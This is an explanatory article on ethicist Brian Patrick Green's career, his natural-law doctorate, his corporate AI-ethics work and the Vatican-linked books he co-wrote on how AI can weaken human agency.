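# Brian Patrick Green: career, books and advisory work in technology ethics

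## How did Green move from genetics to theological ethics?

Brian Patrick Green is a Catholic ethicist who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, in California's Silicon Valley. He has worked with technology companies and the Vatican on artificial intelligence. In 2026, Mark Labberton, host of the podcast *Conversing*, recalled first meeting him through a gathering of Christian scholars held by Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude. Green brings to this work an uncommon combination of a science degree, years of teaching ethics to engineers, and a doctorate on the foundations of Catholic moral thought.

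Santa Clara is a university in the tradition of the Jesuits, a Catholic religious order known for its schools. Its Markkula Center works on applied ethics, supporting research and teaching and sending student interns into hospitals and companies. Green trained in ethics at the Graduate Theological Union, a consortium of theological schools in Berkeley. Its list of 2013 graduates includes Dominicans, Franciscans, Lutherans and Baptists, along with a Center for Jewish Studies and an Institute of Buddhist Studies. Santa Clara's Jesuit School of Theology is also a member, so the two institutions were already close when Green moved between them.

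### From the laboratory to the Marshall Islands

As a student at the University of California, Davis, Green expected to become a physicist. He told Gavin Cosgrave (2018), in *Voices of Santa Clara*, that he tried the advanced mathematics courses but did not much like mathematics. He moved to biology, became interested in genetic anthropology and plant biotechnology, and settled on genetics. The bepress academic profile *About Brian Patrick Green* lists his genetics degree as 1996–2000.

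Green did laboratory work in molecular biology at Davis and did not like that either. He told Charles Camosy, in an interview for the Catholic news site *Crux*, that this was disorienting because he had dreamed of being a scientist since childhood. The bench work apparently put him off more than the science did. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *How Science Changes the way we Think, According to 10 Leading Scientists*, he credits biochemistry and genetics with making him marvel at the complexity of life and at any universe able to produce it.

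With no plan, he joined Jesuit Volunteers International, which sent him to teach high school for two years in the Marshall Islands, a country of low coral atolls in the central Pacific. The United States had tested nuclear weapons there after the Second World War. Green estimates that about ten percent of the country remains seriously contaminated. People can visit those areas, he told Labberton, but they cannot safely live there or eat the food. Rising seas threaten the rest of the country. Almost all of his students came from families that had been affected by radiation or some other technology, going back to the mechanized warfare that reached the islands in the 1940s.

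Green describes both disasters to Camosy as cases of people turning nature into a weapon. Governments did so intentionally when they built nuclear weapons, whereas the people who burned coal and oil did not intend to flood an atoll. Green takes the idea from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, in which Lewis argues that humanity's so-called power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the tool. On this view, any judgment of a technology must include its effects on people who never chose it, such as the Marshallese, who neither designed the bombs nor burned much of the fuel.

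Green told Camosy that the injustice was obvious to him every day on the islands, but that he came to understand its causes and meaning slowly and became fully aware of them only during his doctoral studies. His accounts of the period are all retrospective, and their emphasis has changed slightly. In 2018 he told Cosgrave first that he had discovered he enjoyed teaching, and then that science and technology have social effects. By 2026 he was emphasizing his students' family histories. The order of his studies fits his account of a gradual understanding. When he began his master's degree at the GTU in 2004, he wrote about genes, which he already knew about, rather than bombs or the climate.

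### The master's thesis and the "natural development" test

In his thesis, finished in 2006, Green examined what Catholic teaching permits in the genetic modification of human beings. Judging by his summary for Cosgrave, he seems to have found a more nuanced answer than he expected. The Church runs hospitals and favors healing, so it favors genetic intervention that relieves disease. It opposes intervention merely to enhance a healthy person, or "for messing around", because this helps nobody.

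Green has defended a less tidy position elsewhere than that summary suggests. *Roman Catholicism and Transhumanism*, a 2014 conference talk on work that began with his master's degree, calls therapy "completely unproblematic" but says that enhancement, though the Church views it with great wariness, is "still debatable". Green went back to Pope Pius XI's 1930 encyclical on marriage, which accepted certain eugenic aims provided that the methods were lawful and upright. The Church rejected the methods available at the time, which included forced sterilization and killing the disabled. Green reads the passage as condemning the means but leaving the ends open, so a new, harmless method could change the Church's judgment. He applied the same reasoning to germline therapy, which alters genes that a patient's descendants inherit. A 2008 Vatican document found no acceptable form of it, but no form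 worked well at the time, and Green himself predicted that the Church would almost certainly allow safe therapeutic techniques once they existed. He shows more firmly that the Church does not object to genetic modification as such, and *Transhumanism and Roman Catholicism* (Green, 2015) lists the contrary belief among four myths about the Church.

Green judged whether a manipulation of human beings was acceptable by asking whether it promotes the person's natural development, a test he attributes to Pope John Paul II. Correcting the gene behind a fatal childhood disease passes easily, since the child then grows up as children ordinarily do. Adding height to a healthy child seems to fail. Cases in between are harder to judge. *Transhumanism within the Natural Law* (2024), a journal article that takes issue with some of Green's later work, gives the example of Adderall, a drug that helps people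 with attention deficits to focus and lets people without them focus unusually hard. The drug is therapy for the first group and enhancement for the second, and distinguishing the two requires some standard of normal human functioning.

Green saw that applying the test therefore required knowing what the natural development of a human person is. He told Cosgrave that this question led him to a doctorate about human nature and what happens if people use technology to change it. If human nature is the standard for judging technology, changing human nature would also change that standard.

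### Hume's problem

Green completed the doctorate in 2013 with a dissertation titled "The Is-Ought Problem and Catholic Natural Law". Richard Gula, a priest and moral theologian, coordinated the committee. Its other members were Robert Russell, who directed the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences in Berkeley; John Berkman of Regis College, Toronto; and William Hurlbut of Stanford University.

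Natural law is the view that people can know moral norms by reasoning about human nature and its goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics*, some writers apply the term to any theory on which some moral claims are literally true, and others only to theories with a specific Aristotelian account of purpose in nature. Green is closer to the Aristotelian view, as was Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who gave Catholic natural law its standard form. Aquinas pointed to the natural human inclinations to stay alive, to have children and educate them, to live in society and to seek the truth. The scholastic motto "action follows being" sums up the idea that if you know what a thing is, you know something about how it should act.

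The objection comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Suppose someone argues that human infants die without years of care, that most parents feel a strong pull to provide it, and that parents therefore ought to care for their children. Few people would dispute the conclusion, but it doesn't follow from the premises, which state only facts. Adding the premise that parents ought to keep their children alive makes the argument valid, but that premise already contains an "ought". Natural law theorists also can't simply declare that strong natural inclinations carry authority, because people have strong inclinations to revenge too. Fernando asks whether moral conclusions can follow logically from purely factual premises, and finds four well-known answers from contemporary natural law theorists inadequate.

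Hume's objection mattered to Green's own work because the test in his master's thesis infers what doctors ought to do from how human beings naturally develop. If Hume is right and natural law has no answer, the test has no justification.

### Grisez, Porter and Deacon

In the abstract, Green says he examines two earlier solutions and proposes a third. The first is from Germain Grisez, an American Catholic philosopher who in effect avoids the inference that Hume forbids. For Grisez (2001), in *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment*, the basic precepts of natural law are the primary principles, or starting points, of practical reason, which is reasoning about what to do. A person who studies in order to know something can see that knowledge is worth having, without having to deduce this from the observation that humans are curious. Life and friendship are basic goods of the same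 sort.

These goods are not yet moral rules, since a thief may steal to stay alive. *Germain Grisez's Natural Law Theory* (1989), a critical dissertation, therefore calls the theory two-tiered, because it first lists the basic goods and then uses a "first principle of morality" to govern choices among them. The theory doesn't have to derive an "ought" from an "is" because its reasoning starts with an "ought." Critics object that this version of natural law leaves out nature. Grisez's defenders answer that the goods do depend on what human beings are, but that people can recognize them without a theory of human nature. This answer only partly helps with Green's question, which was what happens to morality when technology changes human nature, because the theory still keeps human nature out of the argument.

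Jean Porter, a Catholic moral theologian, restores nature's role in natural law. *Transhumanism within the Natural Law* adopts her reading of Aquinas, in which a proper description of a creature includes what it is for that creature to do well. Aquinas's account of nature therefore includes value that Hume's "is" leaves out. On this reading, human reason can also reflect on inclinations that other animals follow by instinct. Porter says that nature "underdetermines" morality. It may incline people to rear children in families, for example, without settling which kind of family, and communities must use practical wisdom to fill in the rest. Some Thomists think this concedes too much. A more basic worry is whether anyone educated in modern biology should accept that nature is full of purposes, since biology explains a wing or an eye without treating it as a goal of nature.

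Here Green turned to Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, whose book *Incomplete Nature* tries to explain how purposes could arise from matter that has none. Deacon's simplest case is a hypothetical molecular system that he calls an autogen. In an autogen, some molecules speed up one another's formation and, as a by-product, release another molecule that assembles itself into a shell. The shell keeps the reacting molecules from drifting apart. If something breaks it open near a fresh supply of raw material, the reactions start again and a new shell closes around them. The reactions and the shell's assembly limit each other, and together they restore a pattern that was temporarily missing. Deacon sees this as the first faint form of acting for an end, because conditions can now be good or bad for the system, though no one designed it and it has no mind.

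People at the GTU were discussing the idea. Adam Pryor, who appears on the same list of 2013 doctoral graduates as Green, wrote on Deacon, who served on his committee. Green later recalled a 2010 conversation in which Deacon described ideas he was not yet ready to publish.

Green says in his abstract that Deacon's work influenced the third solution but does not set out the argument, so any account of its steps is partly a reconstruction from his later articles. *Catholic Thomistic Natural Law and Terrence Deacon's Incomplete Nature* (2014) is the closest of these. Green writes there that Thomistic natural law is pre-scientific and needs an updated philosophy of nature, and that Deacon's theory, which is both neo-Aristotelian and compatible with contemporary science, may provide one. The argument probably runs as follows. Living things really have ends, and science can explain how they came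 to have them. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for a living thing as a matter of fact. Human beings are living things whose ends include social and intellectual ones, so a full description of human nature already includes human goods, and moral norms direct choices toward those goods. The 2014 article supports the first steps. A book chapter from about the same time supports the last, since Green holds there that being determines action because "natural being is intrinsically teleological", or directed toward ends.

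A follower of Hume will attack the last step, because having an end does not show that one should pursue it. A tapeworm has ends, and some conditions are good for it, yet nobody ought to promote them, and it is hard to see why even the tapeworm ought to. William Matthew Diem distinguishes the gap between facts and values from the gap between "is" and "ought", and argues that natural lawyers have made their problem insoluble by confusing value with obligation. Deacon's account, if it succeeds, gets from facts to values but does not establish obligation.

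One reply is that natural purposes have an authority that wants lack. On the natural-law website The Underground Thomist, the argument is that human beings are made for families, so family is a real good even for people who would rather be alone. This explains why revenge and child-rearing might have different standing. However, it depends on the word "made". A purpose that a wise creator built in may well carry authority, but the purposes Deacon describes have no creator. Green cannot combine the authority of Aquinas's God with Deacon's mechanism without showing how they fit together.

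A better reply, which Green could give, starts from the fact that people, unlike tapeworms, deliberate. A person who asks "why should I pursue what is good for me?" is already looking for a reason to act, which means looking for something good about acting. Aquinas's first principle, that good is to be done and evil avoided, describes what any deliberating creature is already doing. Such a creature can then learn what is good for it from facts about its nature. This seems to me the most promising form of the argument, though it derives its "ought" from practical reason, much as Grisez does, and uses Deacon's work only to show that the goods are real. It also explains why people should seek their own good better than it explains what they owe to strangers.

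Theologians have also raised objections. *Transhumanism within the Natural Law* objects that Green, who rebuilds natural law on Deacon's work, treats a creature's purpose as something that grows out of its nature, whereas for Aquinas God's providence directs that nature toward its purpose. Zachary Simpson, in *Emergence and Non-Personal Theology*, argues that Deacon's stress on constraint and process undercuts significant features of other theologies built on emergence. Green never accepted all of Deacon's theory. When Deacon and Ty Cashman published an essay on the metaphysics behind it, Green (2016), in *Metaphysics, Theology, and Ethics*, praised their courage and then wrote that he had "to start disagreeing". Deacon and Cashman (2016) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Deacon and Cashman respond to Green, Pryor, Tabaczek, and Moritz*.

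When the theologian Ted Peters asked him in Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 12* (2023) whether he was a theologian, Green called himself a Catholic technology ethicist who is "partly theologically trained". His doctorate still influenced how he thinks about technology. Green (2017), in *The Catholic Church and Technological Progress*, defines technology as a means to an end and judges it by whether it helps people to act well or badly, a test that is of little use without an account of which ends are good. By then he had spent six years asking engineers which ends are good. He started teaching at Santa Clara in March 2011, before he had finished his dissertation.

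## How did he come to direct technology ethics at Santa Clara, and what does the job involve?

Near the end of his doctorate, Green applied for perhaps 50 teaching jobs, most of them in religious studies and theology departments. None of those departments was interested in technology, he recalled in AI and Faith's *Brian Green / Vatican Conference on AI and the Common Good*. Only Santa Clara's School of Engineering wanted him, and he says its leaders could see that technology already had ethical problems.

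He started in March 2011 as an adjunct, meaning he taught particular courses without holding a permanent faculty position. His bepress profile lists him as a quarterly adjunct lecturer until September 2013 and as an adjunct lecturer after that. Elsewhere the profile gives his title as "adjunct professor", and the student newspaper described him as a professor, but the profile's dated list of positions is more exact.

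His main post has been at the Markkula Center, which he joined in January 2013 as assistant director of campus ethics programs. He gave guest lectures, arranged speakers, reviewed applications for ethics grants and researched Catholic teaching on conscience.

By 2017 the data, computing power and algorithms behind AI were all improving, and Green concluded that the field needed attention from ethicists quickly. His colleagues and the center's industry advisers agreed. The center applied to join the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, universities and nonprofits that discusses responsible AI, and Green went to Berlin that year for its first meeting of all partners. By January 2018 the center had created the post of director of technology ethics for him.

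The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics announced the new program on 27 February. Charmaine and Dan Warmenhoven and Roger V. Smith donated money for it, and the center's Opportunity Fund provided more (*Center Launches Technology Ethics Program*, 2018). The first partners were the Partnership on AI and The Tech Museum of Innovation in nearby San Jose. The program also covered cybersecurity, biotechnology, efforts to slow aging, and technology's relationship with religion, so Green could keep working on the questions from his graduate studies.

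Green represents the center at the Partnership. In 2018 he told Cosgrave that its members included Amazon, Apple and Facebook. His colleague Irina Raicu, a former attorney who directs the center's internet ethics program, joined the Partnership's working group on fair, transparent and accountable AI. Fordham University's 2026 biography, *Brian Patrick Green*, still lists the Partnership among the organizations he works with.

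### Sixteen issues for engineers

Green first taught engineering ethics. Within a few months of becoming director, he had designed a graduate course on AI ethics. The course grew out of a "top ten" list of issues that he wrote around 2017 and expanded to 12 for an academic article. By late 2019, he told Camosy, the course covered 16 issues.

Three of the 16 topics concern whether a system works properly and treats people fairly: safety, explainability, and bias and fairness. Good use and bad use are separate topics. Environmental effects, unemployment and wealth inequality concern society at large. Five topics concern AI's effects on the people who live with it: dependency, addiction, psycho-social effects, spiritual effects and "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgment that may follow when people stop practicing it. The remaining three are automating ethics, robot consciousness and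 rights, and artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning machines that match or far exceed human abilities in all areas.

A session on spiritual effects is probably rare in engineering courses. The separate topic of good use fits Green's view that technology is a means and people should judge it by its ends, since an engineer who has only learned to avoid harm still doesn't know what to build. When Camosy asked which issue was most urgent, Green chose the decay of the world's information system, which cuts across several of the 16. "Violence kills the body, but lies kill the mind", he said. He feared that people who could no longer reason about the same reality would lose the ability to cooperate.

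Green still teaches AI ethics in the Graduate School of Engineering, along with space ethics, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Brian Green*. That biography doesn't list the AI ethics course's topics, and the 2019 list of them predates ChatGPT, so the course has very probably changed.

He also supervises undergraduate fellows in technology ethics and environmental ethics. In 2018 he was working with the university's ethics bowl team, which debates moral cases in competitions, and he told Cosgrave that the team's national championship was one of the most exciting things to have happened at the center.

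### Ethics training inside companies

In August 2018, the center released *Ethics in Technology Practice*, a free set of training materials for technology companies. Green made it with Raicu and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher then at Santa Clara who had written a book on technology and the virtues. His share of the work is hard to measure. Omidyar Network, the investment firm that paid for the project, announced it in *Ethics in Tech* (2018), which describes Vallor as the author and Green and Raicu as her collaborators. The set's main toolkit carries only Vallor's name.

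In the overview to *Ethics in Technology Practice*, Vallor, Green and Raicu (2018) compare ethical issues to birds, which are everywhere but easy to miss without practice. Their list of what ethics is not includes legal compliance and religious belief, in the sense of calling something wrong "simply because my religion says so". They first describe ethics as promoting the objective conditions of human flourishing. A natural law theorist could accept that description as written, so Green could teach it to engineers without mentioning Aquinas.

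*Ethics in Tech Practice Workshop*, by Vallor, Green and Raicu, provides sample slides for a four-part company workshop. After an introduction, participants learn to look at a decision through several "lenses". They use the rights lens to identify what a company owes people whatever the consequences, the justice lens to consider who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens, and the utilitarian lens to consider which action would produce the most happiness overall. Two more lenses cover the common good and the character that people form through their habits. The slides include a warning that no algorithm can combine the answers. Participants then learn the toolkit and finally practice on case studies.

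Vallor, in *Ethical Toolkit*, describes seven tools, each a routine for a team to build into its ordinary work:

- **Ethical risk sweeping:** regular meetings to look for possible harms, much as security teams keep testing for weaknesses.
- **Pre-mortems and post-mortems:** imagining how a project could fail ethically, or studying how one did.
- **Expanding the ethical circle:** consulting the people a product will affect instead of guessing what they want.
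- **Case-based analysis:** comparing a decision with earlier ones whose results are known.
- **Remembering the ethical benefits of creative work:** checking that the product still serves the good purpose it started with.
- **Thinking about the terrible people:** working out who will abuse the product.
- **Closing the loop:** gathering evidence of effects after launch and using it in the next design.

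To see how the sixth tool works, suppose a company is building an AI voice assistant that phones older people who live alone, chats with them, reminds them to take their pills and sends their families a weekly summary. The team begins with Vallor's question about who will want to abuse, steal or hack the product. They first think of fraudsters, because someone who has spent months taking friendly instructions from a synthetic voice may well trust another that sounds the same. They then consider relatives, since a son who wants control of his mother's money could collect the summaries as evidence that her mind is failing.

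Next the team considers people who will use the product foolishly. A customer who has missed a pill might ask the assistant whether to take two, and a busy daughter might read the cheerful summaries and stop visiting. The third question is what openings the design has created for any of these people. The engineers notice that their stored summaries record who is lonely and who is getting confused, so a thief who copied the database could identify the people who are easiest to defraud.

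Last, the engineers ask how to remove the openings. They decide to delete recordings within a day, let the older person choose who receives the summary, and pass every question about doses to a pharmacist. They find no good defense against a fraudster who imitates the voice, so someone has to decide whether to delay the launch.

In Vallor's own illustration, a company is designing trackers for children's shirt collars. Its designers realize that predators and jealous partners could use them too, and they shelve the project until they can restrict it to proper uses. Her designers have the power to do that, but in the invented company the head of sales may reply that a competitor is launching in March, and the tool gives the engineers no authority to overrule him.

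Vallor saw part of this difficulty. She writes that a company with a values statement, a chief ethics officer and compulsory ethics training, but no formal procedures or incentives for ethical practice, has little more than "ethics vaporware". Her remedies include recording contributions to risk sweeping in performance reviews and making named people responsible for acting on what teams find, but these measures depend on managers who want them. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of AI ethics toolkits, criticizes them for offering little guidance on power inside organizations, such as what workers should do when raising a concern puts them at odds with their managers.

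There is little evidence that the workshops change behavior. The team tried out some of the material at X, the research company formerly called Google X. In *A Practical New Resource for Tech Ethics*, Vallor, Raicu and Green thank the people there for their feedback but report no results.

### Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce

Green next studied companies that had already built ethics programs. In November 2018 he attended a meeting in San Francisco organized by Salesforce, a business-software company, and the World Economic Forum, the Swiss-based body that brings companies and governments together. The meeting led to the Forum's Responsible Use of Technology project, which Green later co-chaired. The Forum and the Markkula Center published case studies of Microsoft in February 2021, IBM that September and Salesforce in September 2022.

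Green explained the method in Santa Clara University's *How Companies Can Avoid the “Whack-a-Mole” Approach to Ethics*. A company approaches the project with practices that it thinks others could use. Drawing on the company's account, the researchers focus on what it learned and changed, and they don't give advice. Green says the studies are "not a quid pro quo". He acknowledges a weakness in the arrangement, which is that companies want to look as good as possible but only insiders know how a problem arose. The researchers therefore rewrite each paper repeatedly to try to make it more neutral. He says they turn down companies that have nothing to share and only want to benefit from the center's reputation.

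Don Heider, the center's executive director, and his colleague Ann Skeet contributed to the first two studies with Green, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Modeling Responsible Technology*. At Microsoft, the researchers found that one team had made ethics part of its staff reviews. Each member agreed with a manager on a personal goal for responsible AI, and the company was extending the system to other teams. Green and Daniel Lim (2021), in *4 Lessons on Designing Responsible, Ethical Tech*, add that Microsoft had adopted, or begun to adopt, most of the practices that the Markkula Center recommended in 2018. This is good evidence that Microsoft took up the kind of procedure that ethicists favor, but the comparison didn't measure whether its products did less harm as a result.

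IBM had an AI ethics board, but one board could not oversee more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries. *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* (Green and Lim, 2021) describes how the company gave employees known as "focal points" an official role in handling ethical questions within their business units, with a network of volunteers to support the effort. IBM also released free software for engineers, including a package with 70 measures of fairness and 10 methods of reducing bias.

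The Salesforce study is the most revealing because it begins with a dispute between employees and their chief executive, Marc Benioff. In June 2018 employees wrote to him about the company's contract with US Customs and Border Protection, which was then separating migrant children from their parents. They asked him to re-examine the contract and speak out. Benioff resisted dropping it, but he created an Office of Ethical and Humane Use. The World Economic Forum's *Responsible Use of Technology* (2022) describes the office's growth in detail. Staff investigate a concern, then form a recommendation with help from a council of employees and outside experts. The company's leaders make the final decision. This process led Salesforce to prohibit customers from using its platform to sell assault weapons online to individuals. The study does not report that Salesforce ended the border contract.

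Two of that paper's four lead authors, Rayce Smallwood and Christina Zhang, worked for Salesforce. The others were Green and Emily Ratté of the Forum. Salesforce had also paid two full-time employees to run the Forum's project, including Lim, who wrote with Green about Microsoft and IBM. Paula Goldman led the Omidyar Network group that funded *Ethics in Technology Practice*, and Salesforce hired her to run its ethics office a few months after the materials appeared. Corporate technology ethics was a small field. These connections make the studies better evidence of what the companies set up than of how well it worked, though they don't make the studies false.

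### Persuasion and force

Green usually tells skeptical employees that preventing an ethical failure costs less than repairing it, and that a bank or government will not buy from a supplier it can't trust. He thinks the efforts at all three companies are real.

The argument overlooks that a company can earn its customers' trust and still harm people who aren't customers. In the border contract, the customer was the agency, which had no complaint. The people at risk were migrant families, who bought nothing from Salesforce and so could not take their business elsewhere. Salesforce's own employees had to object on the families' behalf, and the company responded by creating a new office but did not cancel the contract.

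Green told Camosy in 2019 that if corporations cannot do the right thing by themselves, "they should be forced to act ethically", through economic or political action. He still hoped that self-regulation could work, but he worried that companies that didn't "get it" would ruin the chance for everyone else, and he thought time was running short. He blamed greed, which he said makes capitalism dynamic but also rewards companies for building addictive apps.

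This is a sensible answer to the charge that voluntary ethics changes little, because it treats voluntary work as a first attempt, with law to follow if it fails. It also fits the case studies better than the commercial argument does. Each of the three companies improved after a stumble, as the Salesforce paper acknowledges. Microsoft improved after users taught its chatbot Tay to post abuse, and Salesforce after its staff protested in public. Green did not tell Camosy what laws he had in mind, or how anyone would know that a company had used up its chance to reform voluntarily. Outsiders would find that hard to judge from his advisory work, since the center also sells companies advice under non-disclosure agreements.

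## What are his main books, and what do they argue about technology and risk?

*Space Ethics* (2021) is the only book on Green's list of publications that he wrote alone, and it shares its subject with one of the courses he teaches to engineers. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics lists him as co-editor of *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics* (2022) and of a special issue of the *Journal of Moral Theology* on AI from the same year. In 2023 he co-wrote *Ethics in the Age of Disruptive Technologies: An Operational Roadmap*, the handbook of the Institute for Technology, Ethics, and Culture (ITEC), an initiative that the center developed with the Vatican's culture office. The workshop materials of *Ethics in Technology Practice* had appeared five years earlier.

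His two other recent books come from the AI Research Group, a group of North American scholars brought together by the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture. Green contributed to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, which came out in December 2023 and in print the next year. He and Paul Scherz, a theologian who has written on risk and medicine, were lead authors and editors of the group's next book, which the *Journal of Moral Theology* published on 17 December 2025. *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that people can lose the ability to direct their own lives even if no machine seizes power, because software increasingly chooses and judges for them (Scherz and Green, 2025). The whole group shares the authorship, so Green may not hold every view in the book, though it draws on his papers in several places.

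### Progress, but not transhumanism

Green edited *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics* with Arvin Gouw and Ted Peters. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human nature. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of their best-known writers, calls human nature "a half-baked beginning". Green's own chapter is titled "A Roman Catholic View: Technological Progress? Yes. Transhumanism? No".

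Scherz and Green cite that chapter when they take the same position on AI. They don't want Catholics to reject new technology out of nostalgia, and they share the transhumanists' fear that AI could threaten human survival. But they disagree with transhumanists about what people should hope for. Transhumanists hope that technology will remove human limits, while Scherz and Green say Christians hope for a happiness that they receive from God and cannot engineer. They also see some value in limits themselves, because one person's needs give other people the chance to freely choose acts of love.

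That last argument also applies to limits Green would remove. A child's fatal disease gives other people occasions for love too, but Green would cure the child. He can't decide which limits to keep from the value of dependence alone, so he still needs the natural-development test from his master's thesis.

Scherz and Green describe a brain implant that researchers developed to detect the activity that goes with an urge to binge on food. The device could then shut the urge down, and it is hard to say whether the patient or the implant would be exercising the self-control. They ask whether a similar device should also suppress fear or a nagging conscience. Green's test gives fairly clear answers for binge eating and conscience. Binge eating gets in the way of a person's development, so treating it looks like medicine, while a working conscience is part of that development, which counts against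 suppressing it. Fear is harder to judge because it can cripple people but also keep them alive.

### The technocratic paradigm

Both of the group's books rely on Pope Francis's idea of the "technocratic paradigm," from his 2015 encyclical *Laudato Si'*. The term describes a worldview in which people and nature are raw material to be controlled. People who hold it try to understand everything through the methods of technology and count any increase in technical power as progress.

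Scherz and Green argue that the paradigm reverses two kinds of value. Tools should matter only for what they help people do, and people should matter for their own sake. Under the paradigm, people want the newest phone though they can barely tell it from the old one, and manufacturers add AI to products that it doesn't improve. Meanwhile, employers speak of "human resources" and discard workers who are no longer useful. Francis thought better intentions would not be enough to fix this, because well-meaning people share the paradigm's assumptions. An engineer may want to help lonely people and still, out of habit, measure success by the hours they spend with the product.

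Francis's alternative was a "culture of encounter", in which people use technology to meet one another instead of living in isolation. Based on this idea, the group advises extreme caution about any technology that replaces human contact. A robot surgeon that outperforms human ones may still be worth having, because patients go to surgeons mainly to get well. But a robot that greets shoppers removes a small act of kindness between strangers and can only simulate patience.

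*Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Matthew Gaudet, Noreen Herzfeld, Scherz and Jordan Wales, also examines what AI researchers mean by intelligence. The group found that the researchers' definitions tend to reduce it to effective problem-solving. An older tradition, going back through the Middle Ages, identifies intelligence with understanding, the experience of seeing the point. The 2025 book extends this contrast from thinking to acting.

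### What responsible agency is

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines a rational agent as one that acts to achieve the best outcome, or the best expected outcome when things are uncertain. Scherz and Green accept this definition for engineering but find it too narrow as an account of people, because it assumes that someone has already decided what "best" means and can calculate it. They define "responsible agency" as voluntary action that a person freely chooses, with reasons, for the sake of human goods.

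Their account of how this works comes from Aquinas. Suppose a woman has two job offers, one with better pay and one with more creative work. Through her intellect, she recognizes that both pay and creativity are good. She then deliberates about which job would contribute more to a flourishing life, a question that no common unit of measurement can settle. After reaching a judgment, she still has to act on it, and she may fail to out of fear or laziness. If she acts well, she also becomes a little more likely to act well next time. On this view, virtues are habits that people need to choose well, and they can be acquired only through practice in doing so.

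Nobody can start that process alone. Children learn to reason and control themselves from their families and teachers, in a language that earlier generations made. Scherz and Green therefore reject the idea that freedom means being left alone. People often want "a friend with whom to act", or an institution that supports them. Scherz and Green also think that predictable behavior can be free. A saint is highly predictable, and so is a good tennis player, whose trained reflexes leave her free to think about strategy. Their criticism of AI is therefore that a company does wrong when it uses predictions to get around its customers' judgment, not merely when it predicts what they will do.

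Scherz and Green deny that AI systems have responsible agency, partly on the grounds that developers fix a system's goals. They argue that the system can choose the means to a goal but cannot ask whether the goal is worth having. Their own account of people weakens this argument. Following Aquinas, they hold that people don't choose their ultimate goal either, because everyone naturally seeks happiness and deliberates about the particular goods that lead to it. An AI system could likewise have one fixed goal and deliberate about many lesser ones. Scherz and Green also argue that an AI system cannot refuse a task it has been programmed to do, but chatbots regularly decline requests. They could answer that developers trained the chatbots to decline, but parents also train children, who can still become responsible agents.

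Their case therefore depends mostly on their other argument, that AI has no inner experience and so does not know what it is doing. They cite the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by looking up characters he cannot read. They also cite the AI critic Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2024 that language models had no obvious way to perform logical inferences. Current models have made that claim outdated, but the argument does not need it, since a machine might reason superbly and still experience nothing. They note that AI research has mostly set aside the question of whether machines have experiences because researchers lack the tools to investigate it. Their conclusion is plausible but not established. Little in the rest of the book depends on it, because a system with no agency of its own can still weaken the agency of the people who use it.

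### How AI weakens it

One way is through nudges, small changes in how someone presents a choice that influence the decision without forbidding anything. Some nudging is unavoidable. A school cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and Scherz and Green would have it put fruit there. A doctor who says a treatment works 80 percent of the time will persuade more patients than one who says it fails 20 percent of the time. Scherz and Green tolerate such framing when the patient has good reason to trust the doctor, though they would prefer a full explanation.

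Scherz and Green are much harsher about prompts that AI aims at one person. A map application might learn when a particular driver gets hungry and send him past a restaurant at that moment. The prompt works by reaching him before he has thought about lunch. They call such prompts "almost always illegitimate", even when a proper authority uses them for a good purpose. For example, social networks can encourage people to vote by showing them that their friends have voted. Scherz and Green approve of that aim but condemn selecting such posts for individual users.

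AI can also take decisions away from people who could have been persuaded. Louisiana's TIGER program was designed to help prisoners prepare for release by suggesting useful resources, but the state instead uses it to deny parole to prisoners it flags as too risky. A parole board can listen to a prisoner and change its mind, but he has nobody to persuade when an official has only a score to go on. The authors also expect AI to centralize power, because it works best with large populations and costs a great deal to build.

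Speed causes further trouble. Email was supposed to save the labor of typing and posting letters, but it produced more messages to answer. Francis called this general acceleration "rapidification". It leaves less time for deliberation, and at the extreme it prevents human control. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated programs traded too fast for people on the floor to follow. Scherz and Green fear that human supervisors on the battlefield may likewise be unable to keep up with the weapons they oversee.

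### The objection from Plato

One objection to the authors' worry about lost skills, or "deskilling", is that people have had similar worries before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will spare people the mental effort that a good life requires. Almost nobody now wishes that writing had not been invented. The fear that students will stop thinking because chatbots write their essays may come to seem just as misplaced.

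Scherz and Green reply that the benefits of writing became clear only in hindsight, so the example shows how hard it is to predict the effects of losing a skill. This reply does little to support their case, because if the effects are unpredictable, they can't be confident that chatbots will do harm either.

Their example of airline pilots suggests a better answer. Automation can handle a whole flight, but pilots typically use the autopilot for the easy cruising phase and handle takeoff and landing themselves, so they still have the skill when something goes wrong. Even so, several crashes, including that of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, happened when pilots suddenly had to take over and were not ready. Pilots don't need to know which emergencies are coming to see that practice is worthwhile. A society that can't predict its emergencies has a similar reason to maintain its skills, especially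 since it may struggle to recover a skill that nobody is left to teach.

The authors use this to rank tasks roughly by how cautious people should be about handing them to machines. They would let machines tighten the same bolt all day on an assembly line, as long as the displaced workers can find other jobs. They want people to keep doing some mental arithmetic even though calculators are everywhere. Work that needs judgment, creativity or empathy should never be left entirely to AI. A student who has never struggled to write an essay will also be unable to tell whether a chatbot's essay is any good.

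This reasoning stops being persuasive when applied to driving. Scherz and Green suggest that traffic teaches patience and care for pedestrians, and they question whether people should hope to stop driving even if accidents fell. But people can learn patience elsewhere, and a pedestrian who dies in an accident loses everything. Another chapter allows that robot drivers might be justified if they keep people safer, so the group may not have settled the question. Green told Cosgrave in 2018 that the more he thought about autonomous cars, the less they concerned him, though he was answering a question about jobs.

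### What the group recommends

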